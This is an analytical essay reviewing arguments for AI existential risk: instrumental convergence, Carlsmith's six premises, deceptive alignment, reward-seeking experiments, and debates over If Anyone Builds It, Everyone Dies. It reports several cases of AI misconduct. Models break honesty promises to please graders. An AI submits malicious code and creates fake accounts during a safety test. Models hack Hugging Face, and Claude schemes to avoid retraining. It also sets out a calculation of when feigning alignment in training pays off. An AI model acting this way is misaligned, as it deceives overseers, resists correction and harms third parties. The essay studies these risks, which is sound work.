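Turner also knew the mathematical case for instrumental convergence well, having helped develop it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains that Turner and colleagues defined the "power" of a situation as the average value an agent could get from it across a wide range of reward functions. They proved that for most reward functions, in many environments, the best strategy tends to lead to high-power situations. In a simplified case, an agent that stays switched on can reach any of three outcomes, while one that lets people switch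 it off can reach only one other outcome. If the four rewards are random and independent, the best outcome requires staying on 75% of the time.

This result applies to strategies that earn as much reward as possible. Later work extended it to some strategies that earn less, and to agents with learned goals. But the extended version still assumes that rewards or goals are chosen at random, so it has the weakness that Garfinkel illustrated with airplane windows. In a footnote, Bales and colleagues draw much the same lesson as Turner. They write that developers will certainly use reward signals, but that what matters is whether the systems will have goals.

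Given Turner's objection, anyone restating the argument has to say which goals training will produce, and why. The objection doesn't show that AI is safe, since a system that pursues green arrows still isn't doing what its makers wanted.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, when he wrote his report. He divided the argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070:

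1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems will make and carry out plans, and will understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
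4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, and will do more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Carlsmith originally put the probability that all six are true at about 5%, and had raised this to more than 10% by May 2022. He originally gave the first premise about 65%, so the 5% total implies about an 8% chance that the other five are true if the first is.

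Carlsmith put less emphasis than some earlier writers on rapid leaps in capability, self-improvement, and scenarios in which one actor dominates the world. He also tried not to assume that AI maximises anything. He thought the problem of machines taking commands literally was specific to one way of giving an AI its objectives. Engineers might use written code, human ratings or plain English, and each could fail to produce the behaviour they want.

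Carlsmith kept instrumental convergence but made it conditional and empirical. If a capable system makes strategic plans in pursuit of a problematic objective, he argued, we should *by default* expect it to seek power in unintended ways. He admitted there could be exceptions, such as an AI that manages an electricity grid and wrongly sends electricity only to town A during storms, but never considers any plan to take control of something else. Training would presumably punish visible attempts to gain power, and might also remove the habit of thinking about them. Carlsmith doubted this would be easy, because the system would understand that power was useful and would have to keep ignoring that fact.

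On the long-horizon premise, he thought it might help to build systems with short-term objectives, since they have less reason to deceive people or accumulate resources. But people want to automate long projects, such as running factories and companies, and training on tasks with many steps may produce long-term objectives even if no one intends them. This extends Ofer's point about Facebook to the whole economy.

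*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later turned Carlsmith's premises into separate claims, to make them easier to compare with evidence. One claim is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Carlsmith's first premise requires an understanding of power, which isn't quite the same, and the review notes that its claims are not identical to his.

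### The version by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann

Ngo and colleagues complained that most earlier arguments used abstract concepts from older kinds of AI, and that the exceptions had engaged very little with deep learning research. Their own argument starts from a particular training method and goes roughly like this:

1. Developers will train AGI much as they train current language models. They will start with pretraining on huge amounts of data and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine the reward.
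2. People make mistakes, so they will sometimes reward behaviour that only looks good. A system that understands its own situation can exploit these mistakes when it predicts that nobody will notice.
3. Training will lead systems to plan towards goals of their own, which will apply over long periods, at large scales and in unfamiliar situations.
4. Some of these goals will conflict with what people want.
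5. Such goals will give a system reasons to gain power, and one way to gain it is to behave well during training so that people will trust and deploy it.
6. Misaligned systems could then gain control of weapons, companies and other sources of power.

"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" concludes that deploying power-seeking AGI would be an unacceptable risk, even if nobody could identify the exact path to disaster. The paper describes parts of its argument as abstract and informal, and asks other researchers to test it.

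The fourth premise is their answer to the difficulty Turner raised. They suggest that, other things being equal, training is more likely to produce goals that consistently correlate with reward, without assuming that a system will want reward itself. They give three ways a bad goal could correlate with reward. If raters keep rewarding claims that are persuasive but false, a system may learn to aim at being persuasive. It may learn to care about the rating process itself. Or it may learn a goal that was merely useful in training, such as acquiring the resources that so many tasks require.

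Ngo and colleagues' evidence for the third premise could support a more hopeful conclusion. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. They take this as a sign that systems learn goals that apply much more widely than their training. That seems fair, but the goal in this case was to follow instructions, which is more or less what OpenAI wanted.

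The fifth premise depends heavily on how far ahead a system looks. Suppose a system wants something its trainers would punish. If it takes one unit now, training will change it. If it behaves well for 1,000 steps, it will reach deployment and can take 100 units. If γ now stands for how much the system itself cares about the future, waiting is worth 100γ¹⁰⁰⁰. When γ is 0.99, this is about 0.004, so the system misbehaves at once and training corrects it. When γ is 0.999, it is about 37, so the system waits. Ngo and colleagues call the second result deceptive alignment. It adds a step to the treacherous turn, in which good behaviour during training earns reward and so protects the bad goal from change.

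They cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which hidden bad behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models. The researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment is evidence about how hard such behaviour is to remove, not about whether it would arise by itself.

| Restatement | Keeps | Drops or plays down | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofer's substitution | Instrumental convergence, the treacherous turn, self-improvement | Nothing | Reward as the agent's goal; rewards that reach far into the future |
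| Carlsmith | Instrumental convergence, as a conditional claim; the danger of deception | The sudden jump, the single dominant system, self-improvement, literal obedience | Incentives to build strategic planners; unsafe systems that are easier to build and still attractive to deploy |
| Ngo and colleagues | Orthogonality, instrumental convergence, the treacherous turn; self-improvement as something that speeds up progress | Goals that programmers write down; the need for a sudden jump | Human ratings that reward what looks good; systems that understand their own training; goals that go along with reward and apply very widely |

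Most of the additions are claims about what engineers will build and what training will do to it, so people can now check some of them.

### Do trained systems pursue reward?

The most direct experiment is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deceptive behaviour. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work, and the experiment tests whether a model acts on what it thinks its grader rewards. Usually nobody can tell, because a model aiming for a high score and one aiming to help its user will both write working code.

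The researchers addressed this by giving the model false information about the grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing what different authorities wanted. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model follows the grader, its behaviour should switch when the grader's preference does. They avoided putting this information in a prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and side with the user, expecting graders to reward that.

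The conflict between the two authorities matters because, in preliminary experiments with documents about only one authority, models tended to infer that everybody else wanted the same thing. For example, a model built to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

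In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. A copy from late in the run broke it 87% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. When the documents swapped these preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. A model loyal to the leadership would have kept the promise in the first case and broken it in the second. For a copy from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

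The researchers used a log-odds scale for their coding experiments, where the gap between two rates p and q is ln(p/(1−p)) − ln(q/(1−q)). On the same scale, the gap here is about 4.2 for the late copy and 0.7 for the early one, so the change in the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in the run and about 2 early in the run.

The documents may also have had other effects. The late copy was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before any document training, so most of the change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. With the early copy, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

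The trend also appeared in coding style choices unrelated to honesty, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on, though the strength of the trend varied from task to task. The model's choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between authorities other than the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested a different OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. A version trained in how to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

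This is good evidence that RL can produce a system that represents its grader and tries to satisfy it. It doesn't refute Turner, who denied only that training with reward automatically produces such a system. The definition used by Højmark and colleagues incorporates his point, since a model counts as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on what it believes the grader wants.

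There is also evidence that it doesn't always happen. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public copies from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a single attempt by a student on a course, and Olmo may differ from o3 in important ways, such as how much RL it went through. But the result is hard to reconcile with the broader claim by Højmark's co-author Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

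Meinke's main point was that people confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The boat that circled for points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A programming assistant is seeking reward without hacking it if it refrains from cheating only because a grader might catch it. Such an assistant might start cheating if it concluded that nobody was checking.

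These results mainly support the second premise of Ngo and colleagues, about systems that understand and exploit their training. They offer less support for the third premise, because a model could care only about its score on the present task. Deceptive alignment requires a model that wants approval as a means to some other end, and the method cannot distinguish such a model from one that wants approval for its own sake.

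### Which traits training favours

Ngo and colleagues assumed that training tends to produce whatever goes along with reward. Several researchers have since tried to make this precise by borrowing an equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the Price equation is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z̄ is how common a trait is on average, and w is how strongly training reinforces a given output. Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention the grader, and training gives these answers a weight of 1.5 and all others a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.08, so the trait rises by about 7 percentage points, to 27%. This result is the same whether or not mentioning the grader *caused* the higher reward.

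*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in an artificial model that chooses from a fixed set of actions. The researchers rewarded a hidden quality of each action and added a trait that was correlated with that quality but didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common, or rarer when they correlated it with low quality instead. They also noted that a trait can't spread if no action ever displays it. This gives some support to Garfinkel's view of the news feed, since training can't reinforce a scheme for manipulating the world until the system happens to try something like it.

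Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a more general framework, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed to measure the pressures that make traits more common. They verified it on a range of models and training methods. One of its predictions is that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, unlike a trick that exploits one video game.

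*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model. Even if a system starts out very unlikely to reason about reward, enough variety in its training can make such reasoning dominant. The boundary between where this happens and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line when starting probability and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability means variety must be multiplied by roughly the same factor to compensate.

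If these models are right, developers can't count on more varied training to solve the problem, the way they might with the green arrow. Varied training favors reward-seeking over narrow tricks because reward-seeking works everywhere. But honestly doing what the user actually wants also works everywhere, so it gets much the same advantage. Reward-seeking does better than helpfulness only where the grader makes mistakes, so the frequency of those mistakes matters a great deal.

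Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can spread good traits. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios broadly improved results on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with open models. Their training was small by industry standards, at 100 steps of 512 answers each. It made GPT-OSS-20B behave better in subject areas the training hadn't covered and when prompts told it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker in the other models. They suggested that their training data might not have been good enough for these newer models, which also had less room to improve.

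Someone who accepts the assumption about traits and reward therefore still has to show that bad traits will prevail. Good scores on alignment tests don't entirely rule this out, because a model skilled at pleasing graders would also score well.

### An attack during a safety test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cybersecurity safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, and in October it published a study of the case, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

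The researchers replayed the scenario with variations. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when they asked it separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful.

This resembles what Carlsmith meant by misaligned behaviour, which is unintended but competent, like an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. Creating fake accounts would also be useful for many different goals, as instrumental convergence predicts. The model's answers suggest that it could recognise harm without this affecting its actions, which is a small-scale example of what the orthogonality thesis allows.

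The incident is much weaker evidence for Carlsmith's later premises. His fourth requires a trillion dollars of damage, and the institute found no damage. Nothing the model did suggests it was seeking more power than the task seemed to need. People also caught it, as Garfinkel expected they would if progress was gradual.

The replays with newer Claude models are harder to interpret. The models attacked less often, which may mean that Anthropic's training had improved. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved well because they thought they were being watched. Someone who already expects a treacherous turn will favour the second explanation, but a real improvement would have produced the same drop in attacks.

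Meinke attributes another incident to reward-seeking. Models pursuing a high score hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Training had surely never rewarded them for that action, so Meinke concludes that they had learned something more general than a list of rewarded actions. That would support the third premise of Ngo and colleagues, at least over the length of a single task.

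### Longer tasks and self-improvement

The premise about incentives has perhaps gained the most support. Bales and colleagues cite the researcher Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that building advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable. Carlsmith also took this possibility seriously, because in 2021 he thought that most AI systems did not plan with any understanding of the wider world, and that this might indicate what kind of AI would be in demand.

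Since then, developers have built agents that can work on their own for much longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

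METR's time horizon measures how much work a model can do, whereas the horizon in the news-feed example is how far into the future a model's goals extend. A model could do the equivalent of 27 hours of work fixing a program and have no goals about what happens afterward. But METR's measure does show that companies want AI for long projects. Ofer and Carlsmith expected this, and thought such projects would give rise to long-term goals.

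METR's results also bear on self-improvement, which Garfinkel found hard to fit into modern AI development and Carlsmith chose not to emphasise. Ofer had defended the idea by pointing out that researchers were already using RL to design neural networks. Ngo and colleagues kept it as a supporting point, writing that progress would probably become much faster once AI could automate building better AI.

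The prospect of AI being used to improve AI now looks less remote. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that they are getting better at tasks that are hard to score. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure that its improved successor would share its goals. But that reluctance wouldn't stop a company from using AI to build the next model.

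A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year. That is very fast, but steady doubling isn't an intelligence explosion in Bostrom's sense, and more money and chips could produce it without any help from AI. The clearest sign of an explosion would be a doubling time that kept shrinking because AI was doing more of the research. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 7.2 months. Something in the real world would stop the process before then, but even a few such doublings would be dramatic.

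There is some sign of acceleration. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.8 doublings. Over the 20 months from March 2025, that is an average of one doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the current rate. But METR changed its tasks during that period, so the comparison is rough.

Self-improvement has therefore regained support in the form Ngo and colleagues gave it, in which AI speeds up research that companies are already doing. The idea that a single system will rewrite itself and leave every rival behind within days has much less support. Several companies are using AI to build better AI at the same time, and if they all speed up together, none necessarily gets far ahead.

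## Whether an argument older than deep learning can rest on facts about it

The experiments on reward-seeking and METR's measurements concern systems that did not exist when Bostrom and Yudkowsky made their case. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, doubts that such facts are what persuades people. In a 2025 forum discussion of a nineteenth-century book that seemed to anticipate modern fears of AI, he argued that if people could foresee the danger long before deep learning, then technical facts about deep learning can't be what supports the belief in any deep way, and that if those facts do support it, the earlier argument lacked that support.

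Barnett was talking only about the belief that catastrophe is *likely*. He accepted that somebody in the nineteenth century could have seen that it was possible. In his example, abstract reasoning available back then justified a 5% chance of catastrophe, and someone who has watched deep learning develop now says 95%. Deep learning is then the main source of that person's concern, unless they would have said 95% all along.

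Raising the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 95% changes the odds from 1:19 to 19:1. The new evidence would have to be 361 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and it would be hard for any set of experiments to provide evidence that strong. Raising the probability from 5% to 10% requires a factor of only about two.

Barnett also suggested that the belief might come from a feeling that artificial life is bad by default and biological life is good. This seems wrong about Yudkowsky and Soares because, as another reader pointed out, they would expect highly intelligent aliens that evolved naturally to be dangerous for much the same reasons.

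### Leonardo and the Wright brothers

One commenter compared Barnett's dilemma to arguing that the Wright brothers' belief that their aeroplane would fly couldn't have rested on technical details, since Leonardo da Vinci had tried to design a flying machine without understanding aerodynamics. A general idea can come before its technical support. But the comparison also supports Barnett's point. Leonardo was right that flight was possible but had little reason to expect his own design to fly, whereas the Wrights had tested wings in a wind tunnel. Anyone who was confident of catastrophe before deep learning was in Leonardo's position, unless they had a good argument that didn't depend on how people would build AI.

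Several replies claimed that such an argument exists, because the danger comes from powerful optimisation in general. Someone who hears that a flood is coming needs to know its direction and how high the ground is, but doesn't need to understand hydrodynamics. On one reader's account, Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will go well only if somebody has a detailed theory of how to express human values in a form that a machine can optimise. Deep learning matters to them because it may produce superhuman optimisers without that theory. Most of deep learning's technical details are then irrelevant, but the argument still depends on the assumption that training on human data can't substitute for the theory, and many critics think it could.

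Another commenter thought deep learning had mainly changed how soon people expect AGI. If the chance of catastrophe given AGI soon stays at 80% while the chance of AGI soon rises from 10% to 60%, the chance of catastrophe soon rises from 8% to 48%. Benchmark scores alone can justify that whole increase. Barnett answered that people could always have expected AGI eventually, so the fact that it is closer is no reason to think it more dangerous, unless deep learning is a riskier way to reach it than a slower method. He is right about how dangerous AGI would be whenever it comes, but someone who wants to know the risk over the next ten years can reasonably care about the date.

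Barnett's claim was partly about psychology. He said he was not dismissing the technical arguments as irrelevant, but thought they did less to determine people's beliefs than those people suppose. One critic applied the same reasoning to optimists, arguing that many people in the nineteenth century presumably thought that machines were tools and that tools always serve their owners, but that this doesn't show that today's optimists have no better reasons.

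### How a new fact can bear on an old argument

The dilemma is less of a problem for some uses of new evidence than for others. A fact can bear on an older argument in at least three ways:

- It **confirms a prediction** if the argument gave people reason to expect it and it would have been more surprising had the argument been wrong.
- It **fills a gap** if it supports a premise that the argument needed but gave too little reason to believe.
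- It **replaces the reason** if it supports the same conclusion by another route, so that the old premise could be false without affecting the new case.

A defender can consistently say that new facts confirm an old argument or fill a gap in it, though filling a gap means admitting that the argument was weaker before. Barnett's dilemma is the biggest problem for someone who has replaced the reason and still claims to have been right all along. They may have been right about the conclusion, but evidence that supports a different argument doesn't count in favor of the old one.

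### What Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis covers

*IABIED Book Review* quotes the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which applies to any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. Barnett inferred from this wording that deep learning is the main reason for Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. But a doctor who says that a disease is fatal with anything like current treatments isn't blaming the treatments. Yudkowsky and Soares could likewise mean that the danger is older than deep learning and that no current technique removes it.

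Either way, the qualification means they have to show something about current techniques. The title leaves it out, but Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, pointed out in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that they often include it in the text. Another critic asked MIRI whether deep learning changes its case and, if not, why not. A MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about what kind of system would reach AGI, which is a good answer for some steps of the argument but a poor one for others.

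The step from bad goals to disaster is that a superintelligence with goals people would reject has reason to take control and may be able to. This step relies on instrumental convergence and doesn't depend on how anybody trains AI, but facts about trained models can still confirm it. Harms mentions an "AI Scientist" from the company Sakana that hacked its environment to get more time to work, and a case in which Claude schemed to avoid retraining. People who accepted instrumental convergence in 2012 had reason to expect behaviour like this, though two small incidents are little evidence of whether an AI could take over the world.

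Predictions also deserve less credit when they were already common knowledge. One critic denied that MIRI had shown any special foresight about AI systems gaming their rewards. In 1998, two years before Yudkowsky founded the organisation, researchers described a simulated cyclist that they had rewarded for riding towards a goal but not punished for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

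Another step holds that a very capable AI will want things, at least in the sense of pursuing them persistently. The chess program Stockfish doesn't want to win the way a person would, but it pursues a win just as persistently, and chess programs did this long before deep learning. It is less obvious that a system trained on text will come to pursue goals across the whole range of its abilities. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for never establishing this, but acknowledges a later Anthropic report that suggests it may be starting to happen. When Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative verdict would get the transcript's author "punished", about 74% of their verdicts were positive. When it told them that a *positive* verdict would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%.

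If the report shows that models want something, it helps fill a gap in the book, though the reviewer was still right that the gap was there. The report also somewhat supports the book's critics, because not wanting to get somebody punished is a very human motive rather than an alien one.

### The analogy with evolution

The step that depends most on training is the claim that an AI will end up with goals its makers didn't intend. Yudkowsky and Soares support it partly by comparing training to natural selection. Selection favoured genes that were copied more, and it produced people who like sweet food and sex, which used to be correlated with having surviving children. Once people had the technology, they invented sucralose and birth control. Nobody watching early humans could easily have predicted this, and by analogy nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has many more options.

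The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, thought the analogy was fine for giving laypeople the gist of training but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. He argued that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would maximise their genetic fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers are trying to do the equivalent. Developers can also watch a model in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up, and shape it in much finer detail. They can look inside it to some extent and train away any general desire for power. Like Garfinkel, MacAskill also objected to counting possible goals. Most directions in which a person could fire a gun miss the target, but that is little evidence that someone who is aiming will miss.

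A defender of the book answered that MacAskill had mistaken one part of the argument for the whole. On this reading, the analogy shows only that the link between training and preferences is complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares then add that some complications are hard to spot and hard to fix, and that others will appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, corrected itself or built new AIs. They write that if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution, their claim would be that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies".

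This is a better argument than the analogy alone, and the quotation shows that they had something like it in mind. But it relies heavily on the added premises. The defender conceded that the chapter doesn't support the claim that some complications are hard to fix. Whether developers can fix them depends on current methods, so we can't settle it by looking at natural selection.

Harms agreed with MacAskill that the analogy has limited value and that developers' ability to plan for unfamiliar situations is a real difference. But he doubted that companies would use this ability carefully enough. That doubt is a judgment about companies and has little to do with evolution or neural networks. Someone with a higher opinion of companies could accept everything else Harms says and be much less worried.

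He had assumed that any imperfectly aligned machine with a genuine chance to disempower people would cause a catastrophe, but MacAskill's comments led him to think that a machine close enough to accepting human correction might not, even if its goals were slightly wrong.

Harms defended the analogy at greater length against the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had objected that evolution never selected for creatures that explicitly cared about fitness. Harms replied that reinforcement learning doesn't select for explicit beliefs either, because reward depends on behaviour. To show what training can't cover, he imagined an uploaded human mind that alters itself until it wants only to work as an accountant and accumulate money. Just as our ancestors never encountered condoms, a language model encounters almost nothing in training about how to treat such a being.

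He also pointed out that the book's online supplement makes the case without mentioning evolution. Suppose engineers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to like red barns, or it might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a much more intelligent system. This argument is about reinforcement learning, so evidence about trained models bears on it directly.

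Bentham's Bulldog's estimate shows how much beliefs about training can matter to someone who breaks the argument into stages. He gave a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training won't align them, 30% that better methods won't either, 40% that people won't shut the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI could then kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6%. Without the two alignment figures, it is about 29%, or eleven times as high. Harms thought that breaking the argument into stages like this tends to make the total too low, partly because it leaves out other routes to disaster.

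Paul Christiano suggested animal breeding as a different analogy, because breeders choose what to select for. He thought that if people bred humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, the resulting humans would quite likely be friendly across the current range of human behaviour, and perhaps far beyond it if the smartest of the friendly ones ran the programme carefully. One objection is that the breeding analogy leaves out the point at which an AI assistant becomes able to take over the world. The assistant would then have options it never had before, and nobody can test in advance how it would respond to them, just as telling a person that they are emperor of the galaxy would not reveal how they would behave if they really were.

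### A simplified picture and the real difficulty

Davis, who had defended steelmanning in 2024, objected to an illustration in a popular article about why AI would be deadly by default. In the illustration, a teal shape stands for the test the AI's makers use in training, and a black shape for the AI they get. Many different black shapes pass the test equally well, and most look nothing like what the makers intended.

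Davis replied that training doesn't choose at random among the solutions that fit the training data, because neural networks are strongly biased towards simple ones. For example, infinitely many curves pass through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). One is the line y = x, and another is y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). At x = 4 the line gives 4 and the other curve gives 10. If a procedure is biased towards simple curves, we can't predict which one it will find by counting the curves that fit.

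Davis thinks the real difficulty is that nobody knows which data would make the *simplest* solution safe. The system that learned to follow green arrows had found a simple rule that fitted every training maze. Better data would fix that problem, but it might not help if training were as unpredictable as the illustration suggests.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to come out differently if its makers trained it twice. Davis cited evidence that deep learning is more regular than that. Researchers can often connect separately trained networks by a continuous path along which performance stays high, and networks trained on different data can represent information so similarly that one can use another's representations. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about evolution and machine learning, adds that very deep networks used to be hard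 to train, and that adding connections that skip some of the layers helped for reasons engineers can understand. The character sees this as ordinary engineering and objects to concluding from armchair reasoning that alignment is intractable.

A MIRI employee thought Davis was quibbling. The employee argued that if nobody knows how to choose the right data, many simple solutions may still fit the data the AI's makers choose, and the makers won't get what they intended. Davis answered that an argument can be bad even if its premises and conclusion are true, as in "All squares are quadrilaterals, all rectangles are quadrilaterals, therefore all squares are rectangles."

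Davis found the situation terrifying and had given MIRI $1,000, so this was not a defence of AI companies. Davis kept much of the worry but gave a different reason for it, which was that future systems will learn more from rewards and less from human writing, so a mistake in the rewards could eventually be fatal. Davis thought these details affect what people should do. A treaty written with that danger in mind might restrict different techniques from one written on the assumption that all training is unpredictable.

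### Which version critics should answer

Bensinger defended the book in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that critics often take Yudkowsky and Soares to think today's alignment research is irrelevant to superintelligence, when they think it is insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure it is insufficient, given that AI might help with the research and people might find more time for it. Bensinger had also written that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything will go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill, whose own estimate is between 1% and 10%, replied that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance. As with Collier's review, much of the disagreement was about the strength of the conclusion.

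Bensinger had also misread MacAskill. He thought MacAskill might be politely describing a 1 in 10,000 chance when he called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important", and inferred that MacAskill was content with how AI companies were behaving. After Shlegeris objected, Bensinger said he should have set out the tensions he saw and asked MacAskill which side he took, rather than arguing against his best guess at MacAskill's view.

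MacAskill and Shlegeris, who were on the same side of this exchange, both turned to AI for a neutral reading. MacAskill used GPT-5 Pro to summarise the book, to keep his own biases out, and Shlegeris asked several models whether Bensinger had summarised MacAskill fairly, and they said he hadn't. Such verdicts are weak evidence. In the argument over Barnett's dilemma, Claude told one of Barnett's critics that the critic had misrepresented Barnett, then backed down as soon as the critic objected.

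MacAskill had expected the book to give the strongest version of its authors' arguments, but some readers wanted critics to supply that version. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the founders of Mechanize treated the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom and complained that it offered parables and vague theory instead of evidence. One reader replied that the founders should have strengthened the argument before refuting it. This reader had discussed the book with friends, who found similar flaws and then ways to repair them.

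Another commenter thought this would be inventing a new view, since Yudkowsky and Soares would almost certainly reject the repaired version. That is a good reason to answer what they wrote if the essay's target was the book. But the essay also treats the book as representative of a wider body of thought, and refuting one weak presentation of an argument is little evidence against the others.

The reader's main repair was to drop the claim that AI will have alien preferences. The reader argued that a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because that person would want things other people don't. This version hardly depends on how anyone trains AI, so somebody could have made it in the nineteenth century. But it needs the premise that one mind will become far more powerful than everybody else, and another commenter put the chance of that within ten years below 0.001%.

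## What an author's later account of the meaning is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares are alive, so anyone who repairs their argument can ask them whether they accept the result. An author's answer is harder to use when it concerns something written long ago. Yudkowsky has given several such answers about the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which uses up the Earth to do it. He says he was talking about an AI whose goal nobody had chosen, and he calls the version most people know, in which an AI carries out a careless order too well, a distortion.

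If he is right, many critics have refuted a version of the example that he never gave. But he could have changed the example to fit a later debate, or remembered the gist correctly and added the details later.

### Four views of authorial intention

In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), the literary critic William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that authors have no special authority over what their works mean, and that readers should judge a poem by its words and their public meanings. If a poet intended something that the poem doesn't convey, explaining the intention in a letter doesn't make it part of the poem's meaning. They imagined a critic writing to T. S. Eliot to ask whether a line of "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock" alludes to John Donne, and thought that Eliot's reply would settle nothing about the poem.

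They made an exception for practical messages, which succeed only if the audience correctly works out what the sender intended. An email about hostile AI is more like one of those than like "Prufrock". Still, their view is about right for judging Yudkowsky's early critics. Nobody could have evaluated a premise that he had in mind in 2003 but didn't write down, so the critics weren't at fault for missing it.

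E. D. Hirsch argued in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that a text means what its author meant by it, as long as the words could convey that to other people, and that this meaning never changes. The text's significance, which is how its meaning relates to a particular reader, situation or later idea, does change, even for the author. A novelist who rereads an early book and finds a new theme in it has discovered something about its significance.

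Hirsch also thought that people can mean a whole type of thing without thinking of every instance. A parent who tells a babysitter to keep the children away from anything sharp has ruled out the potato peeler, even if the parent never thought of it. In the same way, an author could have meant to include a kind of AI failure that nobody had yet named.

The historian Quentin Skinner argued in "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969) that nobody can have meant something they could never have come to accept as a correct description of what they meant. For example, historians had credited Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer, with a view on the separation of powers because he compared the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. But that doctrine arose long after his death, in response to concerns he didn't have.

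Skinner's rule excludes descriptions of an author's meaning that the author could not have accepted, but it doesn't guarantee that the ones the author does accept are correct. The rule concerns the author at the time of writing, so a description that depends on a classification they learned later can't be what they meant, however sincerely they now endorse it.

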